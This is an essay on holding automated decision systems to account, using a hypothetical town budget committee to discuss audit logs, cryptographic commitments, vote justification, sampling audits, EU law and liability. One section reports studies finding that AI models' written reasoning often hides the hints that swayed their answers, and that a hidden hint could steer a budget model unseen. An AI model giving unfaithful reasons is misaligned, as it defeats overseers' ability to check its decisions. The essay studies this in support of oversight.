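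The consequences can be informal. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, but they can expose a failure, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. For Bovens, though, some consequence must be possible, or the actor is only supplying information. Publishing a budget system's code is not enough for accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting residents beforehand is not enough either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

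Software fits this definition badly. A language model can produce explanations and answer questions, but switching it off doesn't punish it in any ordinary sense. The actors have to be the people and organisations around it. For the budget committee, the arrangement might look like this:

| Who answers | For what | To whom | What can happen to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee members | Giving the system its authority and keeping it in use | Town council and voters | They lose their seats |
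| Operator | Running the announced version and keeping records | Committee and independent auditor | It loses its contract or a deposit |
| Vendor | Defects it knew about or should have found | Committee and courts | It pays damages |
| Appeal reviewer | Decisions on appeals | Courts | The court annuls the decision |

### Before the system decides

The people bound by the decisions should authorise the delegation, directly or through a body they elect. If a town council votes for it in public, residents know whom to blame. The vote should also settle what the system may decide. Ovadya and colleagues use the term "scope of authority" for a body's powers, the subjects they cover and the outside limits on them. A company's finance committee, for example, gets its scope from the charter, the bylaws and board resolutions.

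The budget system might be allowed to divide 10 million among existing services, but not to borrow, close a service or change its own instructions. The treasury's payment software can enforce the total by rejecting any larger transfer. The ban on closing a service is harder to enforce, because a budget could keep a clinic open but leave it too little money to employ a doctor. The committee should therefore decide in advance which body will settle disputes about the system's scope.

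An expiry date gives the council a regular occasion to hold members to account, because those who want to renew the system's authority must defend its record. Without one, members can leave the system in place for years and never have to explain why.

### Naming someone who has no power

A committee could also satisfy Bovens's definition by naming one official who answers for everything the system does. She would explain each budget to the council, which could dismiss her for a bad one. But if she can't inspect the system, change its settings or stop a payment, she is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and the blame she takes protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

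One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Many early accounts blamed the operators, who had relied on misleading equipment that other people had designed.

Naming such a person also weakens the incentives that accountability should create. The official cannot prevent the next bad budget, and the vendor and members who could prevent it have less reason to try. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026), an article on arbitration law, gives a useful test of whether a human arbitrator exercises judgment over an AI's draft. The arbitrator must review the draft instead of accepting it automatically, have the expertise and evidence to evaluate it, be free to reject it, and take personal responsibility for the award.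 Elish's objection applies when an institution imposes the responsibility without providing the other three conditions.

An institution should match each person's responsibility to what that person controls. Under the Albanian Constitutional Court's principle, public powers stay with the officials who hold them. This helps identify who must answer for the system's decisions, but those officials also need the means to check the system.

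### Records of what the system did

A useful log of the operator's conduct includes the model version, the instructions, every document and ranking the system received, the output, and who made each change and when. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that logs are ordinary files, which someone can rewrite to describe events that never happened. This is one more reason for someone other than the operator to hold the records and to receive each entry as soon as it is written. Each entry can also include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that altering an old entry would break the match with every later one.

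The program can also be tested, but only simple programs can be tested completely. If five members each rank three budgets, there are 6⁵, or 7,776, possible combinations of rankings, and a computer can try all of them. With ten budgets there are about 6 × 10³², too many to try. Kroll and colleagues stress that tests on some inputs cannot establish what a program will do with the others. Reading the code doesn't always help, since experts can miss even malicious code.

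One recommendation is to design systems that produce evidence of their own conduct. The basic tool is a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It fixes a file's contents without revealing them, and its maker can later open it with a key. A plain digital fingerprint of a member's ranking would not hide it, because anyone could compute the fingerprints of all six possible rankings and see which one matched. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a long random number.

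With commitments, the committee could check a secret rule or secret ballots as follows:

1. Before anyone submits a ranking, the operator publishes a commitment to the program.
2. The operator publishes a commitment to each ranking it receives, and gives each member the key to check their own.
3. The program runs, and the operator publishes the result.
4. The operator publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applied to the committed rankings, gives that result.
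5. Anyone can check the proof. If a dispute reaches court, the court can order the operator to open the commitments.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In one classic design, the prover scrambles the secret differently in each round, and the checker randomly makes one of two requests. An honest prover can answer either request, and neither answer alone reveals the secret. A dishonest prover can prepare for only one request, so it fails half the time and has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds.

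In a Borda count, anyone can check an option's total by multiplying the commitments to its scores. Suppose the commitment to a score of v points is gᵛhʳ, where g and h are fixed public numbers and r is random. The calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number, so nobody can practically work back to v. Budget B receives 1, 1, 2, 2 and 0 points from the five members. Multiplying their five commitments gives g⁶hᴿ, where R is the sum of the five random numbers. Once the operator reveals R, everyone can confirm that B's total is 6 without seeing any member's score. Each ballot also needs a proof that it contains the scores 2, 1 and 0, because otherwise someone could submit a score of 20.

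Commitments can also prevent rigging of the draw in the committee's maximal lottery (60 per cent for A, 20 per cent each for B and C). The operator and the five members each commit to a number from 0 to 99, and then all open their commitments. They add the numbers and keep the last two digits, so that 0 to 59 selects A, 60 to 79 selects B and 80 to 99 selects C. If at least one of the six picks at random and keeps the number secret until everyone has committed, nobody can steer the draw. The rules must also cover anyone who refuses to open their commitment after seeing that they would lose.

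### What the proof leaves out

A valid proof establishes only that the operator applied the committed program to the committed data. The proof would still be valid if the program secretly added two points to A's score or a department had inflated its costs. Kroll and colleagues describe proofs of particular properties, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's sex were different, but somebody must first decide which properties matter.

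An operator can also refuse to open a commitment, or destroy the key. The committee would then know that the operator had misbehaved but not how, so the contract should let the committee assume the worst. Proving that a large language model produced an output takes far more computing than producing it. For now, rerunning the saved model on the saved inputs is usually more practical, although whoever does this needs access to both.

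### Reasons that anyone can check

Even a perfect proof would not show a losing department why the committee's rule was a good one. Suppose two members rank three budgets A, B, C and a third member ranks them C, B, A. The Borda count selects A, but choosing the budget that the fewest members rank last would select B. *Arguing about Voting Rules* (Cailloux and Endriss, 2016) proposes a system that could defend A without mentioning the Borda count.

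The system would first ask whether budget A should win if only the first member voted, since it is that member's favourite. It would then ask whether all three budgets should tie if only the other two members voted, since their rankings are exact opposites. Finally, it would ask whether the first member should decide the result when all three vote, because the other two cancel out. Anyone who answers yes to all three questions has accepted that A should win.

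These steps use principles that social choice theorists call axioms. Faithfulness requires a lone voter's favourite to win. Cancellation requires a tie when voters are evenly split between every pair of options. Reinforcement requires that if two separate groups vote by the same rule and some options win in both, exactly those options win when the groups vote together.

The same method can justify B in the five-member committee, despite its majority cycle. Two imaginary members with opposite rankings, C, A, B and B, A, C, cancel out, so by reinforcement adding them should not change the result. The seven rankings are then A, B, C twice; B, C, A twice; C, A, B twice; and B, A, C once. The first six form two complete cycles, in which each budget comes first, second and last equally often. Any rule that treats all members alike and all budgets alike must give a three-way tie among those six.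 The seventh ranking, B, A, C, therefore decides the result, and B wins.

Members 1 and 2, who prefer A, can still object that imaginary voters should not settle a real budget. Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, did not allow imaginary voters in their experiments. They define a justification as a set of axioms and a minimal set of applications of those axioms that forces the result. At least one voting rule must satisfy all the axioms, since otherwise they could be used to justify any result. They show that, under this condition, the same set of axioms cannot justify two different results for the same rankings, although different sets can.

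Their program examined all 216 ways in which three people can rank three options. In 204 of them, one option beats each of the others by a majority. The program could justify that option in all 204, and in 168 it didn't need the axiom that such an option must win. It found no argument for any other result. In the remaining 12 cases, which are majority cycles, it could justify only a three-way tie.

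Finding the arguments for one result took 5 to 30 minutes, even in these tiny elections. Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022), in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, report a method fast enough for decisions of practical interest. But the explanations may still be long. In simulations for *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024), which studies a related way of explaining votes, explanations tended to be longer when the winning margin was smaller. The losers are therefore likely to get the least readable explanations in the closest votes.

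A committee could also wait for the result and then publish only the axioms that suit it. It should therefore agree on a list of axioms, ranked by importance, before the vote. Boixel and Endriss suggest using such a ranking to make decisions when members can't agree on a voting rule.

### Reasons from a language model

An axiomatic argument for a decision can be valid no matter how the system reached that decision, and anyone can check that the result follows from the axioms. A language model's reasons are harder to use because, as Hofweber and colleagues warn, they may be sensible and still have had nothing to do with the decision.

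*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether the reasoning that models write out before answering shows what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. A department that hid a hint in its funding request might therefore influence the budget without any sign of it in the stated reasons.

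In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models separately whether X was greater than Y and whether Y was greater than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and supported each with a plausible argument. The rate of such contradictions was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The research organisation METR found in 2025 that models nearly always revealed their use of a clue when they had to reason through it to benefit.

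Written reasoning therefore seems to be a more reliable record of hard calculations than of small influences on a judgment. The models in these studies are old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones may do better or worse. A budget decision is probably more like the hint experiments than like a hard calculation, because a model can favour one department's case without needing to write out any steps.

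A committee can test a stated reason without trusting it. If the system's stated reason for rejecting C is a cost overrun, an auditor can remove the overrun from the file and run the system again, several times if its answers vary. If the system still rejects C every time, the overrun was probably not decisive. The result applies only to that file, but the test gives better evidence than asking the system whether its explanation was honest.

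### What a random audit can find

Suppose a system decides thousands of grant applications a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. If auditors review n decisions at random and recognise every error they see, the chance that they find no errors is 0.98ⁿ. For 150 reviews this is 0.048, so the auditors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

If reviewers found no errors in the sample, the system's error rate would probably be below about 2 per cent, but not necessarily zero. If they found three, the average number in such a sample, the rate would still be quite uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.7 per cent.

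Auditors need much larger samples to find rare errors. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, a sample of 150 has only a 14 per cent chance of including an error, and a 95 per cent chance requires a sample of about 3,000. One rigged decision among 10,000 has only a 1.5 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 150. Auditors may also overlook errors in the decisions they review. If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong and auditors miss half the errors in a sample of 150, their chance of finding at least one falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

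An average error rate can also hide harm concentrated in one group. Suppose people with a particular disability submit 2 per cent of the applications and the system wrongly rejects all of them. The overall error rate is still 2 per cent, and the sample will contain about three of these applicants. To detect this, auditors have to draw a separate sample from each group they are concerned about, so they must first think of the group.

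Checking a sample of decisions against the rule will not reveal that the rule itself is unfair, because an unfair rule can be applied without error. This kind of audit also cannot work for a committee that adopts one budget a year, since 150 decisions would take 150 years. The committee can instead test the system on old or invented budgets, but somebody has to choose them, and the operator must not know them in advance.

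### Can a decision be open to appeal and still be final?

Appeals, unlike audits, seem to force a choice between making an automated decider final and making it accountable. If a human reviewer can replace the system's decision, the human has the last word, but if nobody can replace it, the people it harms have no remedy.

Arbitration deals with this by separating procedure from merits. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, for example, courts cannot correct most errors of law in an arbitrator's decision. A reviewer of the budget system could likewise look only at the procedure. If the procedure was defective, the reviewer would cancel the budget and have the system decide again. The operator would answer to the reviewer for the procedure, but the reviewer would never choose a budget.

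The separation works well for a Borda count, because two competent reviewers would agree on the correct result. It is less clear for a language model that weighs arguments. A reviewer asking the seemingly procedural question of whether the model considered the clinic's evidence can end up judging the merits, by reasoning that nobody who had read the evidence could have chosen B. A reviewer who can order any number of new decisions also effectively makes the final decision, because they can keep cancelling budgets until the system chooses the one they want. The rules should therefore list the defects that justify a new decision and require the reviewer to identify one.

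An appeal on the merits gives a human the last word only in the cases that are appealed. Suppose a system decides 1,000 grant applications, 50 applicants appeal and the reviewer changes 20 decisions. The reviewer has the last word in those 50 cases, and the system's decision stands without review in the other 950. The dilemma therefore applies to each appealed case, but the system still makes the final decision in most cases. These figures would not measure the system's accuracy, since applicants rarely appeal against grants they should not have received.

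Whether an appeal on the merits or a review of procedure is better depends on why the group delegated the decision. If it wanted to commit itself, for example to refusing extra money to departments that overspend, an appeal on the merits would let those departments hope to be bailed out again, while a review of procedure would not. If the system decides who receives a benefit, commitment matters less and a wrong refusal can leave a person without an income, so there is a strong case for letting a human reconsider the merits.

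### European rules

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

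In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would escape the rule, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

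In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked beyond formal authority to real authority. A vendor that supplies a "recommendation" may therefore have to answer for a decision that somebody else signs. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It suggested that telling a person how different data would have changed the result could be enough. This is close to testing a stated reason by changing the file. A plausible story that the system produced afterwards would not meet the standard.

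The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement partly answers Elish, because an organisation cannot meet it by naming someone who has no power to intervene. The high-risk category includes some systems that help judges or arbitrators apply the law to facts.

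These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including the administration of justice. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. Until the duties apply, an institution that wants trained overseers and reliable logs may have to require them in its own contracts.

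Both laws fit collective choices poorly. Article 22 protects a person who is the subject of a decision, so it does not cover a department that loses money under budget B. It probably does not cover the clinic's patients either, because the system chose a budget for the whole town and did not assess any of them. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include dividing a town's budget. The committee would have to create its own right of appeal for the people its budgets affect most.

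### Evans's proposals for arbitration

Evans argues that American law leaves an "accountability gap" when a machine arbitrates alone. A human arbitrator signs the award and can be questioned about misconduct. When a system decides, its developers disclaim responsibility for particular results, and the parties may not understand how it works. He thinks Congress, not the courts, should decide whether to allow such awards, and he proposes six elements for a law allowing them.

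Each party would have to agree specifically to a decision by a computer program, so a standard arbitration clause would not be enough. The system would have to produce reasons that parties and courts could follow. Developers or administrators would have to test it for discrimination and keep monitoring it. The law would define the responsibilities and liabilities of developers, arbitration institutions and parties. Courts could annul awards because of malfunctions, systematic bias or processing failures, and could examine the system as well as the award. Congress might also exclude some disputes, such as civil rights claims.

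The specific consent requirement would protect consumers from discovering too late that a program will decide their case. The proposal on responsibility is less complete, because it would require the law to identify who is responsible but doesn't suggest who that should be. The new grounds for review would also require unusual evidence, since a losing party can't show systematic bias from a single award and most other awards are confidential. A court would need access to the institution's records, or to an auditor who had seen them.

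The explanations Evans demands are useful only if they are true. A language model could easily satisfy a law that required only written reasons for an award. Requiring a saved copy of the model and its inputs would be more useful, because an expert could then check whether the stated reasons had affected the result.

### Compensation

People harmed by a decision can be compensated even when nobody deserves blame. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

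The case was small, but its approach is sensible for automated deciders. The organisation that uses the system can test it, insure against its mistakes and demand a contribution from the vendor, while a person who loses a grant can do none of these. If the organisation has to pay for errors regardless of fault, it has a reason to reduce them until further improvement would cost more than it saves.

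Existing law covers only some of the harm an automated decider can cause. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates people only for death, injury, and damage to property or data, not for purely financial losses. A department that lost 1 million because of a software error would have to rely on a contract or other law.

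American courts generally give arbitrators, and the organisations that administer arbitration, immunity from claims over their awards, so that losing parties can't punish them for unwelcome decisions. A human arbitrator with immunity can still lose their reputation and future work. If an institution that ran an automated arbitrator had the same immunity, and its contract also protected the vendor, a party might have no one to claim damages from. Immunity could reasonably cover honest judgments on the merits, but it is hard to defend for a failure to test the system or keep its records.

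### Suspension and revocation

Compensation helps people harmed by past decisions but leaves the system in charge. A committee can also suspend the system or revoke its authority. Members may put this off if it requires a new political fight each time, particularly if they chose the system themselves. They can instead agree in advance on a result that would automatically trigger suspension.

For the grant system, the rule might be that if an audit of 150 randomly chosen decisions finds eight or more errors, staff take over all decisions until the operator has explained the cause. A system with an error rate of 2 per cent would reach that threshold in about 1 per cent of audits, and one with an error rate of 8 per cent would reach it in about 92 per cent. A lower threshold would catch more bad systems but interrupt more good ones.

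The operator has a strong interest in the error count, so it should not select the sample or decide what counts as an error. The committee also needs staff who can take over on the day the system is suspended. Without them, the committee will be tempted to ignore the suspension rule, and the operator will know that.
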